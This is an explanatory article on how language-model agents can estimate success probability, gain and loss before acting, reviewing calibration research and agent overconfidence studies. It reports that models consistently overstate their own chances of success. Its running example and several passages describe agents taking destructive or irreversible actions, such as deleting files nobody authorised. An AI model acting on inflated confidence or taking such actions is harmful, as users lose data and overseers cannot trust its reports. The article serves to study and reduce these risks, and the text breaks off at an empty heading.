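# Risk-aware action selection for language-model agents: estimating cost, reward and the probability of success before acting

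## What an agent has to weigh before it acts

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task by taking actions (shell commands, calls to other software, messages to people) and reading the results. Risk-aware action selection is a family of methods that put numbers on an action before it runs: how likely it is to work, what is gained if it works, and what is lost if it fails. The agent then uses those numbers to decide whether to act, check something first, ask a person, or do nothing. Interest in these methods is recent, and it arose because an agent's mistake can now be much worse than a wrong sentence on a screen. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) lists costly bookings, database changes and irreversible commands among the things agents now do.

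### The agent loop

The software developer Simon Willison's working definition of an agent is a language model that runs tools in a bounded loop to achieve a goal. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software. The program combines the user's request, its standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a directory. If the model requests a call, the program runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model replies to the user, which can take hundreds of tool calls.

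Suppose a user asks an agent to free some disk space. The agent lists the contents of the drive, and the output (the observation) includes a large folder with an old-looking name. The agent could now delete the folder, check whether anything still uses it, ask the user, or leave it where it is. These are the candidate actions. The model produces one of them as text, the program carries it out, and the loop repeats.

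Nothing in this loop requires the model to estimate how likely an action is to go wrong or how much harm it could do. The model may write that the folder "looks safe to remove", but no rule turns that phrase into a decision. Codex's prompt does include instructions about when to ask the user's permission for a command, but these are rules written in advance, not an estimate of how this deletion will turn out. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) observe in *Calibrate-Then-Act* that agents' checking habits are often static, which means they don't change with the stakes. For example, ChatGPT's Deep Research always asks one round of clarifying questions before it searches, and the coding agent SWE-agent starts by reading through the existing code.

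### The expected value of an action

To do better, the agent needs a success probability *p*, a gain *G* if the action succeeds and a loss *L* if it fails. It also helps to count a running cost *c*, meaning the time or money that the action uses up either way. Set the value of declining at 0. The expected value of acting, which is the average result with each outcome weighted by its probability, is then

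EV = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *c*

Acting beats declining when this is above zero. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*G* + *L*) > *L* + *c*, so the action threshold is

*p* = (*L* + *c*) / (*G* + *L*)

Suppose an agent is deciding whether to delete a folder. Deleting it saves the user 10 minutes if nobody needs it, but rebuilding the contents takes 500 minutes if somebody does. Running the command uses almost no resources. If the agent estimates a 0.95 probability that nobody needs the folder, the expected gain is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 minutes and the expected loss is 0.05 × 500 = 25 minutes. Deleting it would therefore lose the user 15.5 minutes on average. Deletion is worthwhile only if the probability that nobody needs the folder exceeds 500/510, or about 0.98.

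The threshold depends on the stakes, not on the agent's confidence. If the lost contents took only 50 minutes to rebuild, the threshold would fall to 0.83, and the same confidence of 0.95 would justify the deletion. If the running cost exceeded the gain, the threshold would rise above 1, and no level of confidence would justify it.

Declining is not the only alternative, either. Say a one-minute check shows for certain whether anyone needs the folder. In 95 cases out of 100 the agent checks, deletes and gains 10 minutes; in the other five it checks and leaves the folder alone. The plan is worth 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 minutes, which beats both deleting blind and doing nothing. (Decision theorists call the gain from learning something before choosing the value of information.)

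*Risk*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, gives the usual long-run argument for judging a choice by its average outcome. A bet that costs 40p and pays £1 if a fair coin lands heads has an expected profit of 10p, and over enough bets the average profit will almost certainly be close to that. The argument holds only if the chooser can survive the losses. The chapter gives the example of a startup investment that pays back tenfold with probability 0.2 and otherwise loses everything. The expected return is 200% of the stake, but an investor who puts in all their money every time is almost certainly bankrupt after ten rounds. An agent that tidies thousands of small folders is like the coin bettor, but one that might wipe the only copy of a company's records is closer to the investor, and the average is a poor guide for it.

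Other papers use versions of this formula under different names. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, give a correct answer 1 point, a wrong one −λ and an abstention 0, which makes the threshold λ/(1 + λ). The folder example's ratio of loss to gain, λ = 50, again gives a threshold of 0.98. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, choose a confidence target *t* first, state it in the prompt, and set the penalty for mistakes at *t*/(1 − *t*), so a target of 0.9 gives a penalty of 9. *Learning Hierarchical Procedural Memory for LLM Agents* (2025) applies nearly the full formula to stored procedures. It estimates *p* from each procedure's past successes and failures, subtracts the expected failure cost from the expected reward, and falls back on the model's ordinary reasoning when no procedure scores high enough.

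Some scores leave out the loss. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), which deals with agents that move around a physical or simulated space, rates how likely a scenario is, how much an action would help if the scenario holds, and how much movement and communication the attempt takes. It has no term for damage, which may be fine where a failed attempt mostly wastes a trip. But the same kind of score would rate deleting the folder at +9.5 minutes, so the agent would go ahead.

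The probability *p* is the chance that an action serves the user, which is 0.95 for deleting the folder. The chance that the command succeeds in deleting the folder is a separate probability and is almost certainly higher, and an agent that confuses the two will confidently take destructive actions. The probability that a single action succeeds also differs from the probability that the whole task does. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) defines the task-level quantity as the "probability that I succeed". *AgentPRM* (2025) connects the two levels by valuing an action at the expected probability that the task will succeed once the agent has taken it.

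Multiplying the probabilities that each step succeeds does not, in general, give the probability that the whole task succeeds, because the steps may depend on each other. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a task with two steps, both of which must succeed, where a single toss of a fair coin decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so a rating of 0.5 is correct for each, and the product is 0.25. With these same ratings, the task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, and never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails.

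### Acting on facts the agent cannot see

When the agent chooses, it is already settled whether anyone needs the folder, but the agent can't see the answer. It sees a name, a size and perhaps a date, and has to act on a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. The standard model for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process, in which actions change a hidden state and the agent gets only observations that depend on it. The agent should update its belief by Bayes' rule as new observations arrive. Suppose four in five unneeded folders have gone untouched for two years, but only one in five needed folders have. An old date then multiplies the odds that the folder is unneeded by four, from 19 to 1 up to 76 to 1. The probability rises from 0.95 to about 0.987, which is past the threshold, and deletion becomes worth about 3.4 minutes, though the perfect check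 would still be worth more. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes ordinary agents as going straight from the text of everything so far to the next action, with no explicit belief, so two histories that support the same belief can lead to different actions merely because the wording differs.

### Calibration and discrimination

These calculations all depend on *p*, and an estimator of *p* can fail in two separate ways. It is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the actions it rates at 0.8 succeed. It discriminates if it gives higher probabilities to the actions that succeed than to those that fail. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates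 don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Three measures are in common use.

- Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in the bin. Zero is best.
- The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better.
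- AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet: draw one correct and one incorrect prediction at random, and AUROC is how often the correct one carries the higher confidence. A coin flip gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Here are three made-up estimators, each rating the same 100 folders, of which 80 are safe to delete.

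| Estimator | Ratings | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.80 for every folder | 0 | 0.160 | 0.50 |
| Inflated | 0.99 for the 80 safe folders, 0.90 for the 20 others | 0.188 | 0.162 | 1.00 |
| Informative | 0.95 for 80 folders (76 safe), 0.20 for 20 folders (4 safe) | 0 | 0.070 | 0.88 |

The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination. The constant estimator lacks only discrimination and the inflated one lacks only calibration, yet their scores are almost the same, so a single Brier score can't show which property is missing. ECE has a different weakness because it depends on the choice of bins. The 0.188 in the table assumes a separate bin for each rating, and combining the bins for 0.90 and 0.99 lowers it to 0.172 with no change in the estimator.

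If the agent acts on these ratings with 10 minutes to gain and 50 to lose on each folder, the threshold is 0.83. With the constant estimator, it deletes nothing and gains nothing. With the inflated one, it deletes all 100 folders and has a net loss of 200 minutes. With the informative one, it deletes 80 folders and has a net gain of 560 minutes. If the loss is raised to 500 minutes, the inflated estimator does best, but only because the new threshold of 0.98 happens to fall between 0.90 and 0.99.

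Inflated ratings are easier to repair than constant ones. Someone with records of past outcomes can map inflated ratings onto observed success rates and keep the ranking, but no mapping will get information out of a constant. Ding and colleagues applied this kind of mapping to a model's stated confidence in its answers to PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, and reduced ECE from 0.618 to 0.029. Discrimination may be harder to get from agents. In *From Sequence to Structure* (2026), a model's stated confidence predicted failure on a set of airline tasks with an AUROC of 0.485, which is close to chance. The probability that the model assigned to its own text scored 0.205, so its ranking was mostly backwards. Developers' documentation offers builders little help with either fault. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5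 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

### Where the weighing can sit

The easiest place to weigh risk is in the agent's own prompt and reasoning. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the model produce a set of uncertainty signals, each between 0 and 1, alongside every action. However, the model may state its doubts and then act anyway. Wang and colleagues told models from 2025 that the penalty for a wrong answer could be up to 100 times the reward for a right one, and the models still answered nearly every question. Ding and colleagues got better results when they supplied the probabilities as well as the costs. In a puzzle where a model can pay to look inside boxes or guess which one holds a prize, even a small model could follow the best policy. Models may have less trouble choosing an action than getting good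 estimates to base the choice on, but a box puzzle is very different from working on someone's computer.

The weighing can also happen outside the agent, in a separate estimator that scores candidate actions or a guardrail that allows, holds or blocks a proposed action. Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, trained a small model to choose among asking the user, searching, acting reversibly and acting irreversibly. Its score is predicted success minus a weighted interaction cost and a weighted risk of an unauthorised irreversible action. They use the score only to rank the options and don't assume that the predictions are calibrated. That is reasonable for picking the best of several options, but not for comparing one option with a fixed threshold.

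Training can instead teach the model to do this weighing itself. *Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration for Efficient LLM Tool Use* (2026) objects that a trained policy needs retraining whenever prices change, while an operator can quickly adjust the weights of an explicit score. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) offers a way round this, at least for answering questions, by training the model to follow whatever confidence target the prompt states, without an outside rule. An earlier method with the same aim failed to produce different behaviour at different targets, so this is evidently not easy to train.

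Wherever the weighing sits, the work of building or auditing it runs in roughly this order:

1. Estimate the probability of success, and find out how far to trust a figure like 0.95.
2. Work out what the action can damage and whether anyone can undo it. A folder in the recycle bin is not a 500-minute loss.
3. Set the value of success and the penalty for error in a common unit, and settle the attitude to risk.
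4. Score the candidate actions, declining included, and decide whether to act at all.
5. Decide whether to check or ask before acting.
6. Count what the weighing itself costs in delay, fees and interruptions.
7. Test whether the agent's behaviour actually follows its estimates.

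## Estimating the probability of success

Language models usually overestimate their chance of completing a task, often by 20 percentage points or more. Their estimates also do a poor job of distinguishing tasks they will complete from tasks they will fail. An agent that uses these estimates unadjusted in the expected-value formula will accept tasks it should decline.

### Predictions before and during a task

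Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested Llama, GPT and Claude models on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python programming tasks. They showed each model a task, warned that failure would be very costly, and asked for the percentage chance that it could solve the task in one attempt. The model attempted the task separately. They switched off hidden reasoning because a reasoning model could otherwise solve the problem before giving its prediction.

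Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved. Most had an AUROC above 0.5, meaning their estimates ranked tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell as general ability rose, and AUROC seemed to rise too. Most Claude models nevertheless had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models. In the Llama and GPT families, more capable models were no better at predicting their own success.

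Barkan and colleagues then tested the models on decisions where these errors would cost money. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. An accepted contract paid $1 if the code passed its tests and cost $1 if it failed, while declining paid nothing. The model learned the result of each accepted contract, and the whole history stayed in its prompt. The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model then in the study had solved and 193 that every model had failed. The experiment covered all 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half the contracts overall were unsolvable. A model that accepted everything would break even on average, and one that accepted only the solvable contracts would average 50 cents per contract offered.

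The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures and earned much more on the ninth contract than on the first. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted about half the time, which is the right share. GPT-4.1 barely changed its predictions or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed around zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

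The models that improved did so mostly by accepting fewer contracts, without getting much better at telling good ones from bad. This still helps if their ranking is better than chance, because they drop the contracts they rated lowest. The prompt also told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so an agent without that instruction might learn less.

Were the choices at least consistent with the estimates? For each level of profit so far, Barkan and colleagues looked for a cut-off such that the model accepted contracts it rated above it and declined the rest. These cut-offs matched nearly all of the decisions. They also show how a model weighs gains against losses. At its cut-off *t*, a chooser with a profit of *w* dollars is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

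*t* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *t*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

where *u* is the value it attaches to each level of profit. If *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1, a cut-off of 0.6 gives *u*(−1) = −1.5, which means that losing a dollar counts one and a half times as much as winning one. A chooser that cared only about the average would have a cut-off of 0.5. All the models were more cautious than that.

So the decisions were roughly rational given the models' estimates, and the losses came from errors in those estimates. Even after failing half the time, every model went on predicting success rates above 50%. The models' caution partly offset this overconfidence, but it might not at other stakes. The stakes never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether models adjust to them. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, where the penalties did change, the models hardly adjusted.

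Barkan and colleagues found that agents' estimates did not consistently improve as they saw more of a task, although the researchers had expected them to. They tested ten OpenAI and Claude models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, allowing up to 70 tool calls per task and asking for a new estimate after every call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Only four models, all from OpenAI, were significantly better at ranking tasks by likelihood of success after submitting their answer than after the first tool call.

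The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first, then fell below its starting value. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would eventually solve, but later it also rose slowly on tasks they would fail. Reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning models.

### Judging a finished piece of work

In Barkan's experiments, the agent rated its own work as it went. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* instead had one copy of a model do the task and another copy estimate the chance of success. The tasks were 100 problems from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark in which the average fix changes 107 lines of code across four files. The estimating copy could read files but not run anything. It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished patch (the proposed code change).

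The table gives the average estimates after the work was finished. The last two columns convert these estimates to expected values, counting a success as +1 and a failure as −1, so a task with success probability *p* is worth 2*p* − 1.

| Model | Predicted success | Actual success | Predicted value per task | Actual value per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | +0.46 | −0.30 |
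| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | +0.54 | −0.56 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | +0.22 | −0.46 |

Someone who relied on GPT-5.2-Codex's average estimate would accept all 100 patches, expecting to gain 46 points, but would actually lose 30. The errors were also mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 0.3.

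Estimates made before any work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than estimates made afterward. AUROC was 0.62 before and 0.58 after for GPT-5.2-Codex, 0.64 and 0.55 for Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.53 and 0.51 for Gemini 3 Pro. This is probably because a finished patch usually looks plausible, and the reviewer judges how it looks instead of how hard the problem was. For example, one task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimate before the work was 45%, because the fix depended on an exact internal name that would be hard to know without a reference. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

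This evidence is only suggestive, because with 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, the 95% confidence intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they are 0.50 to 0.75 before and 0.46 to 0.70 after. For Claude Opus 4.5, they are 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. All four include 0.5, so the estimates might not distinguish successes from failures at all.

Estimates made partway through a run were no more helpful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on tasks that went on to succeed than on tasks that failed. Gemini 3 Pro was an exception, as its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64. Barkan and colleagues saw Claude models' confidence rise during a task, possibly because their models rated their own unfinished work, whereas here a second copy of the model read another agent's partial log and was told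 to look for signs of confusion. Either way, a change in confidence during a run isn't a reliable warning of failure.

### Small and large models

The more recent *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a terminal. It tested GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, and two small models with 9 billion parameters each. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success before acting. The study then compared this estimate with the model's actual success rate over up to 32 attempts per task.

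| Model | Success on TBLite | Overestimate | Success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 13 points | 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 22 points | 32% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 38 points | 22% | 41 points |

GLM-5.2 looks much better calibrated, but much of its advantage seems to come from succeeding more often, which brings its results closer to its optimistic predictions. Adding the columns together gives predicted success rates on TBLite of roughly 86%, 77% and 80% for the three models. These predictions span 9 points, while the real success rates span 31. On one Terminal-Bench task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both predicted an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

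Comparable figures for closed models released since mid-2026 are hard to find, so the newest agents may be better or worse than this. These experiments also count a task as a success if it passes its tests. They don't measure how well an agent can estimate the probability that an action will do no harm, which is what matters when deleting a folder. A model that predicts test results fairly accurately could still be very bad at predicting harm.

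### Recalibrating on past outcomes

The cheapest remedy is to map stated confidence onto past success rates, as Ding and colleagues did with the PopQA answers. One common way to do this is Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*as* + *b*))

Here *s* is the raw score, often the log-odds of the stated confidence. The parameter *b* moves all the estimates up or down, and *a* spreads them out or pulls them together.

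Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower success rate, so the fitted curve can otherwise take any shape. Suppose an agent succeeded in 3 of 10 tasks it rated at 0.7, 2 of 10 it rated at 0.8, and 6 of 10 it rated at 0.9. The success rate falls from the first group to the second, so the method merges them and assigns both 5/20, or 0.25. The last group gets 0.6. Isotonic regression can correct errors with irregular shapes that Platt scaling can't, but it needs more data, because the steps in the curve mostly reflect chance when the groups are small.

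In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, recalibrating GPT-5.2-Codex's reviews with Platt scaling cut their calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.01. The error would probably be higher on new tasks, because with 100 tasks, chance alone can easily move an observed success rate of 35% by 5 points.

However, recalibration can't improve discrimination. Platt scaling, for example, leaves AUROC unchanged (provided *a* is positive). Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) give an extreme example in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* They recalibrated the probabilities that a small coding model assigned to its own text and got an almost perfect ECE of 0.002 on Python tasks, but the AUROC was 0.52, close to that of the constant estimator in the folder example.

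How much recalibration helps depends on the stakes. For example, an agent might be offered 100 tasks, scoring +1 for each success and −1 for each failure, of which it would complete 35. If it estimates a 0.73 probability of success for every task, it accepts them all and loses 30 points. If recalibration lowers every estimate to 0.35, it declines them all and scores 0. If it could tell exactly which tasks it would complete, it would score 35. Recalibration therefore prevents the loss, but to gain anything the agent also needs discrimination, the ability to distinguish tasks it would complete from tasks it would fail.

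A fitted curve may also become inaccurate when the model, the prompt or the mix of tasks changes. The results from Suvarna and colleagues are mildly encouraging. Success rates fell by 10 to 24 points between TBLite and Terminal-Bench, but each model's overestimate grew by only 2 or 3 points. Subtracting the overestimate measured on TBLite from the estimates on Terminal-Bench would therefore have made the average estimate nearly right. But both benchmarks consist of automatically graded terminal tasks, and there is no reason to expect the same correction to work for other kinds of task, such as booking travel.

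### Asking for reasons to doubt

If there are no past outcomes to fit a curve to, a developer can change the prompt that asks for the estimate. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* also tested an adversarial reviewer, which was told to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table compares the reviewer's estimates with the ordinary ones and with two ways of combining them. Each cell gives AUROC, then ECE.

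| Method | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.62 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.77 | 0.64 / 0.38 |
| After the work | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.51 / 0.66 | 0.55 / 0.37 |
| After, looking for bugs | 0.55 / 0.30 | 0.57 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.24 |
| Lower of before and after | 0.57 / 0.32 | 0.53 / 0.65 | 0.54 / 0.31 |
| Higher of before and after | 0.68 / 0.44 | 0.51 / 0.78 | 0.65 / 0.46 |

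Having the reviewer look for bugs gave the lowest ECE for all three models, but it more than doubled the cost per review for GPT-5.2-Codex. Sometimes this adversarial reviewer found a real problem. In one case, a patch that added a missing field to a library catalogue's search failed after the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success. The adversarial reviewer had found that later code would still drop the field and had given the patch a 25% chance.

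When most tasks fail, subtracting the same amount from every estimate improves calibration without helping to predict which tasks will fail. The adversarial prompt had nearly this effect on GPT-5.2-Codex, lowering its estimates by 0.11 on successful tasks and 0.12 on failed ones. Platt scaling makes this kind of correction better if there are outcomes to fit. The prompt lowered Claude Opus 4.5's estimates by 0.08 on successes and 0.16 on failures, and Gemini 3 Pro's by 0.05 and 0.18, so the search for bugs may have added information, but neither difference was statistically significant. All three models remained overconfident by 20 to 40 points.

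Taking the lower of two estimates is simpler still, since it requires only a second estimate. This reduced ECE for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 but barely helped Gemini 3 Pro, and it did not usefully improve discrimination. The higher estimate discriminated best for GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5, even though it was the most inflated. A developer with past outcomes might therefore get better results by recalibrating the higher estimate. Nobody seems to have tested this, and the pattern could be due to chance because it comes from 100 tasks.

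Relying on agreement among several models is not a safe alternative. Before work began, all three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they agreed, they nearly always predicted success.

### From single steps to the whole task

Some agents rate each step instead of the whole task. Even if the steps were independent, multiplying these ratings would be risky, because small errors in them can greatly change the product. Over 50 steps, the product is about 0.36 if each step is rated 0.98, but 0.61 at 0.99 and 0.22 at 0.97. An estimator that is consistently one percentage point too high or too low would normally count as excellent, but here its estimate for the whole task would be off by 15 to 24 points.

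The steps of a real task also tend to depend on each other, as in the coin example. Suppose an agent understands the job in 60% of tasks and then gets every step right, while in the other 40% it misreads something and gets each step right with probability 0.95. Averaged over tasks, each step still succeeds 98% of the time, but the chance of completing all 50 steps is now 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.95^50, or about 0.63.

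The failures that Suvarna and colleagues studied don't look independent. Repeating a step was one of the most common faults in all three models' failed runs. Failures also cluster on particular tasks. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 42% of its attempts on TBLite. If every attempt at every task had an independent 42% chance of success, 32 attempts per task would solve practically all of the tasks, yet the model never solved 15% of them.

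Agents can also recover from mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, the effective success rate per step rises from 0.98 to 0.998, and the chance of completing 50 steps rises from 0.36 to 0.90. *AgentPRM* gives the example of an agent that clicks the wrong link on a website and then presses the back button. The click was a mistake but hardly affected the outcome, which is a reason not to rate steps as right or wrong.

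*AgentPRM* instead trains a second model to estimate what reinforcement-learning researchers call the action value, or *Q*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = the expected final outcome if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and then carries on as it normally would

If success is scored as 1 and failure as 0, *Q* is the probability of success. It already accounts for later mistakes, their correlations and the agent's ability to recover, so there is no need to multiply per-step success probabilities.

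Training examples are hard to get because nobody can observe a probability directly. A common method restarts the agent after each recorded action, lets it finish the task 16 times, and labels the action 1 if any run succeeds. These labels are far too high to be probabilities. If an action leaves a 10% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 16 independent runs succeeds is 1 − 0.9^16, or 0.81. The average result of the 16 runs would be a fair estimate of *Q*, but it takes just as much computation.

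*AgentPRM* uses temporal-difference learning, which takes less computation and needs only complete runs and their outcomes. The last action's label is the actual outcome. For an earlier action, the label is the value model's previous estimate plus the changes in its estimates from then on, with later changes counting for less. Success at the end of a run therefore gradually raises the estimates for the actions that led to it. *AgentPRM* also trains the model to match the change in *Q* from one action to the next, which helps it recognise useful detours, such as leaving a page to log in before posting a comment.

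The agent can then consider several actions at each step and keep those with the highest values. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, a 3-billion-parameter model using the widest search completed 76% of its tasks. The same search reached 57% with a scorer trained on final outcomes alone, and 54.5% with one that gave every step the final score of its run. The restart method needed almost twice as much generated text to train its scorer, and its agent did slightly worse, at 70.5%.

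These results show that the values are good for choosing between actions, but not that a value of 0.8 means an 80% chance of success. A developer should therefore recalibrate the values before comparing them with an action threshold. The values also describe only one particular agent, because a better agent recovers from more mistakes and so has different true values. *Q* covers only the task's own outcome, so it could stay close to 1 even if the agent deleted someone else's files to make room.

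### Learning to predict the outcome

A separate predictor can also learn from records of an agent's runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) fits a simple model that estimates the probability of success from features of the whole run, such as how uncertain the agent was about its wording in the early steps and how that uncertainty changed. This method can be used with any language model that exposes the probabilities of its generated words.

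Mammen and colleagues predicted success from the model's internal state, a long list of numbers that the network computes as it generates text. They recorded this state at the end of each action, averaged it over the run, compressed it to 64 numbers, fitted a logistic regression to predict success, and applied Platt scaling. Across three small coding models and three kinds of task (shell commands, database queries and Python), this method's AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.58 to 0.80 for the features of the visible run.

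So a model's internal state can contain information about failure that its stated confidence doesn't. But the method requires access to the model's weights, so customers of closed models can't use it. It also rated completed runs, which helps in deciding whether to accept a result but much less in deciding whether to run a command halfway through a run.

Training can teach the agent to state better estimates itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards success alone, so the model gains nothing from admitting doubt. Damani and colleagues added a calibration term to the reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), for models that give a single answer. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, applied the idea to agents. At every step the agent states a confidence *c* that the whole attempt will succeed. Once the outcome *Y* is known (1 or 0), each step earns the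 reward

1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This reward is one minus the squared error that the Brier score averages, and stating an honest probability maximises its expected value. If the true probability is *p* and the stated probability is *c*, the expected reward is 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*c* − *p*)², which is highest when *c* = *p*. With a true probability of 0.3, stating 0.3 earns 0.79 on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.43.

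Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning that it usually fails. Its average confidence dropped from 0.48 to between 0.08 and 0.16, and an agent that gave the same low estimate for every task would also have had a low ECE.

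Discrimination also improved somewhat, with AUROC over the first three steps rising from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. This figure reflects both the ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones and the ability to tell good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Hathidara measured the two separately and found that the gain was in recognising hard tasks. Among attempts at the same task, AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no detectable improvement. In TextWorld, another text-based simulator, this same-task AUROC improved a little in the first few steps, but the gain disappeared later in the run. An agent trained this way is therefore better at declining unsuitable tasks than at noticing that its current attempt has gone wrong.

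Hathidara's results also give a reason for caution when auditing such estimates. In a set of recorded runs, the trained model's confidence had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.85 across three environments, while a predictor that used only the step number and output length scored 0.79 to 0.86. Failed runs tend to last longer, so an estimator can score well just by lowering its estimated probability of success as a run goes on. Comparing estimates made at the same step removes this effect.

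### Choosing a method when past outcomes are few

A new agent has no track record from which to estimate its chance of success. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) tested four older models on 316 prediction tasks using tabular data, and found that the models' ratings of their own ability at a task were comparatively unreliable. The spread of a model's predictions was a better guide, since a model that gives nearly the same answer for every case probably can't tell the cases apart. These models were not agents, but checking the spread takes almost no extra work and would have raised doubts about Gemini 3 Pro, whose estimates before starting work averaged 99%. When no outcomes are available, the sensible options are to use a bug-finding reviewer or take the lower of two estimates, and to assume the result is still too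 high.

Even a few outcomes are useful. If an agent completes 7 of its first 20 tasks, its true success rate is probably between 18% and 57%, a wide range that still rules out a claimed rate of 73%. With so little data, it is safest to use the observed success rate for every task of that kind, or to lower all the stated estimates by the same amount. The second option keeps the model's ranking of tasks, so it makes sense only if there is some evidence that the model succeeds more often on the tasks it rates as more likely to succeed. The developer can also include the past results in the agent's prompt. In Barkan's experiment, a handful of results made the Claude Sonnet models more selective, but not GPT-4.1.

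The outcomes used to estimate the probability of success should come from the same kind of work as the task at hand. Ren and colleagues found that for one model only 19% of the variation in performance was between datasets. The rest was between tasks on the same dataset, so doing well on one was little evidence of doing well on another. Running the agent on tasks with known answers also helps, because the actions it declines in real use produce no outcomes to learn from.

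Platt scaling becomes reasonable with around a hundred outcomes, ideally with some held back to test the fit. Isotonic regression and predictors based on internal states need several hundred or more. Mammen and colleagues had only 200 shell-command tasks, compared with about 1,000 tasks of each of the other two kinds. Their weakest model completed just 45 of the 200. For that model on these tasks, the predictor based on averaged internal states had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.70 for the one based on visible features. Training the agent itself takes even more attempts, and Hathidara's live training used 2,880 for each version of the reward.

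Very high thresholds are a problem for all of these methods. Deleting the folder with 500 minutes at stake required a probability of success of at least 0.98. To establish that probability from records alone, at the usual 95% confidence level, an agent would need about 149 comparable deletions with no mistakes, or more than 230 with one mistake.

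## Estimating what an action can cost and whether it can be undone

The threshold for deleting the folder was 0.98 only because a mistake would lose 500 minutes. If the folder goes to a recycle bin and takes five minutes to restore, the threshold drops to 5/15, or about 0.33, and the agent no longer needs a record of 149 flawless deletions to justify going ahead. It is often easier to find out what an action can damage and whether anyone can undo it than to refine the estimate of success.

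### Running costs and damage

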